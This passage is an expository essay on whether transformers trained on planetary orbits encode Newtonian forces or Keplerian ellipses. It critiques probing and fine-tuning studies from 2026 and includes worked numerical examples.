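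A planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 was at (0.9801, −0.1987) one step ago and is now at (1, 0). If it continued in a straight line, it would next be at 2 × (1, 0) − (0.9801, −0.1987) = (1.0199, 0.1987). Its acceleration is (−1, 0), and multiplying by Δt² = 0.04 gives a correction of (−0.04, 0). The predicted position is (0.9799, 0.1987), and the true one is (0.9801, 0.1987). The Keplerian method uses the fact that the planet moves 0.2 radians around the circle per step and advances it by another 0.2, which gives the exact position.

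The formula does much worse on elongated orbits. The training data include ellipses with a half-axis of 0.5 that bring the planet within 0.1 of the sun. At that distance the acceleration is 100, and the formula predicts a horizontal position of −3.5 when the true one is −0.29. A network that predicts such passages well from two positions must therefore compute something more elaborate than this formula. The force can be decoded from the network, but this does not establish that the network computes its predictions by applying the force in steps.

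### What the decodable force shows

Because GM is 1 for every orbit in these experiments, the force is always the same function of the current position, which the network receives as input. A probe can recover the force from any layer that transforms the two coordinates in enough different ways for some weighted sum to approximate **r**/|**r**|³. Random weights can produce many such transformations, so an untrained network might also score well. Liu and colleagues do not report an untrained network's score, so it is unclear how much of the 0.999 comes from learning.

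The untrained network would not explain why the force is less readable in the network with 100 visible positions, which also receives the current one. Training must have affected how the layers arrange the information. The size of the difference is hard to interpret, though, because R² gives most weight to the largest values, and the force varies by a factor of about 1,300 between the closest and most distant points across the orbits in the data. A drop from 0.999 to 0.9 could come almost entirely from a few close passages. Changing the encoded force and checking the predicted path would directly test whether the network uses it.

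Liu and colleagues did not give their repaired networks the transfer test either. The original claim was that the transformer fails to apply Newton's law to new tasks. Their February 2026 preprint responds by showing that a differently trained network encodes the force. These findings concern different properties and do not contradict each other. To run the transfer test, someone would have to fine-tune the Newtonian and Keplerian networks, along with an untrained one, on the same small data sets and compare how they extrapolate.

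Such a test would also need to vary the central mass, and two positions would then not be enough to predict the next one. If GM were 2 instead of 1 in the worked example, the same two positions would be followed by about (0.940, 0.199) instead of (0.980, 0.199). A network needs at least a third position to infer the mass, so the two-position repair would not work unchanged on the data of Vafa and colleagues, where the star's mass varies tenfold. Their six-month intervals are also too long for a small-step method to work on the innermost planets. A planet 0.3 astronomical units from a star like the Sun completes about three orbits between observations, so the sensible way to predict its next position is to continue the ellipse.

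### Whether fine-tuning erases the force

In a second reply, *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) question the transfer test, arguing that fine-tuning changes the representations it is supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size and compared several ways of getting the force from it, using 50 test sets outside the range of the training data.

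| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw input | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning of the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning of the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

The probe on the unchanged network predicted the force much better than the one on the raw input, so the network had made the force easier to read. This weakens the claim that a poor map of the bins rules out a representation of the force. After full fine-tuning, speed and distance from the star were harder to read from the neurons that changed most, while mass was as easy to read as before. Internò and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning overwrote the physics.

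However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning. All the fine-tuning examples had a star of one solar mass, whereas the original network's training data covered a wide range of masses, and the probe seems to have had labelled examples from that range. No method can learn how force depends on the star's mass from examples in which the mass never changes. Training the probe on the same one-solar-mass examples would show how much of the gap comes from the data. Internò and colleagues also call their full fine-tuning an "inductive bias probe", although they fine-tuned only on force and did not repeat the procedure with many synthetic tasks.

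The evidence that the network has learned Newton's law is also incomplete. Symbolic regression on the probe's output gave 1/r² plus a remainder that depends on the distance and the star's mass, whereas Newton's law multiplies 1/r² by the masses. A correlation of 0.91 also leaves about a sixth of the variance unexplained.

Internò and colleagues make a stronger case that fine-tuning can mislead in general. In a simulation of exploding stars, their network predicted the next state badly, and a probe on it estimated the energy with an average error of 140 per cent. Full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18 per cent, presumably by teaching the network what it had not learned before. So results after fine-tuning, good or bad, may not reflect what a network had already learned. The inductive bias probe guards better than a single task against mistaking new learning for earlier knowledge, because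 it looks for a pattern across many small data sets. A network could also do badly after fine-tuning despite having the relevant knowledge, but when Vafa and colleagues varied the length of fine-tuning on Othello from 10 to 500 steps, the transformer's scores changed only slightly. They do not report a similar check of whether gentler fine-tuning would improve the orbit network's extrapolations.

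Both results may well be right, since a network can encode an approximate force without relying on it when it learns a new task.

### In what sense the ellipse is worse

A planet's position and velocity in a plane are four numbers. The size, elongation and orientation of its elliptical orbit, together with its place on the ellipse, are also four. If the central mass and direction of travel are known, each set determines the other, and astronomers routinely convert between them. *On the Reparameterization Between Cartesian Position-Velocity Vectors and Orbital Elements* (2026) examines this conversion. The Keplerian network therefore has a complete description of the planet's state. It could even calculate the force, since the ellipse and the planet's place on it give the distance r.

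Kepler's laws and Newton's law are just as closely related. *Constructive Euclidean Proofs of the Equivalence Between Keplerian Orbits and Newton's Inverse-Square* (2026) recounts how Newton derived the inverse-square force from Kepler's ellipses and his rule that a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. An inverse-square force also produces ellipses, or open curves for bodies that escape. Kepler's variables are convenient because three of the four stay constant while the planet moves. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) counts Kepler's compact model as a gain in understanding over a smooth curve through the recorded positions.

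In his blog post on the work, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu likewise accepts the Keplerian network as a valid world model and suggests that more varied tasks would favour a Newtonian one. His view is more moderate than that of the paper, which describes long-context networks as curve-fitters that memorise.

Newton's description has two advantages over Kepler's, both of which appear only when something other than the sun acts on the planet. First, a short push, like a tap on the pendulum, changes only the velocity in Newton's variables, but in Kepler's it usually changes the ellipse's size, elongation and orientation together. Velocity is therefore the better candidate for a causal variable. Second, if another planet pulls on the first, Newton's description needs one more term of the same form, while the path is no longer an ellipse. One can still describe the path with an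 ellipse that changes from moment to moment, but calculating the changes requires the forces. Neither study's training data included pushes or interacting planets, so representing forces instead of ellipses would not have helped any network in training.

Evidence that a model has learned a force may not show that the force is Newton's. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, compare an inverse-square force with one that grows in proportion to distance, like a spring's. With GM = 1, both give an acceleration of 1 at radius 1, so the circular orbit in the worked example is the same under both, and no recording of it could distinguish them, however long. Releasing the planet from rest at radius 2 would distinguish them, because the inverse-square force accelerates it at 1/4 and the spring-like force at 2. After 0.4 time units, the planet's distance from the centre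 differs by 0.138 between the two laws. If each reading has a typical error of 0.1, a single release leads to the wrong law about a quarter of the time, but the average of twenty does so only about once in a thousand. Vafa and Liu's data include orbits of many sizes and shapes, which is enough to distinguish these two laws.

*JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports a network whose latent variables oscillate at frequencies proportional to a^−1.4991, where a is half the long axis of the elliptical orbit. This almost exactly matches the a^−1.5 given by Kepler's rule relating an orbit's size to its period. But the training trajectories repeat at those frequencies, so a frequency analysis of the raw data would give the same result. The match shows that the network preserved the periods, but not whether it learned Kepler's laws or Newton's.

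A harder test is to change the solar system after training. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) tests four related orbit-predicting networks with heavier bodies, more elongated orbits, longer predictions and more planets. With four planets, all four networks had a larger average error than they would have had by predicting that every planet stayed where it was. The simulated planets exerted no forces on each other, so each one still followed its own ellipse and the networks needed no new physics. The masses also differed from those in training, which may explain part of the failure, but a network that had learned Kepler's or Newton's description as a general rule for one planet should have been able to apply it to each of the four.

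Researchers can also build part of the answer into the network. Vafa and colleagues contrast their result with *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos et al., 2023), which trained a network on orbital data and recovered Newton's law of gravitation. That network represents bodies and the interactions between them, and its design imposes Newton's laws of motion, which relate force to acceleration. Because the design already described motion in terms of forces, the network only had to find how the force depends on mass and distance, and the orbits were enough for that.
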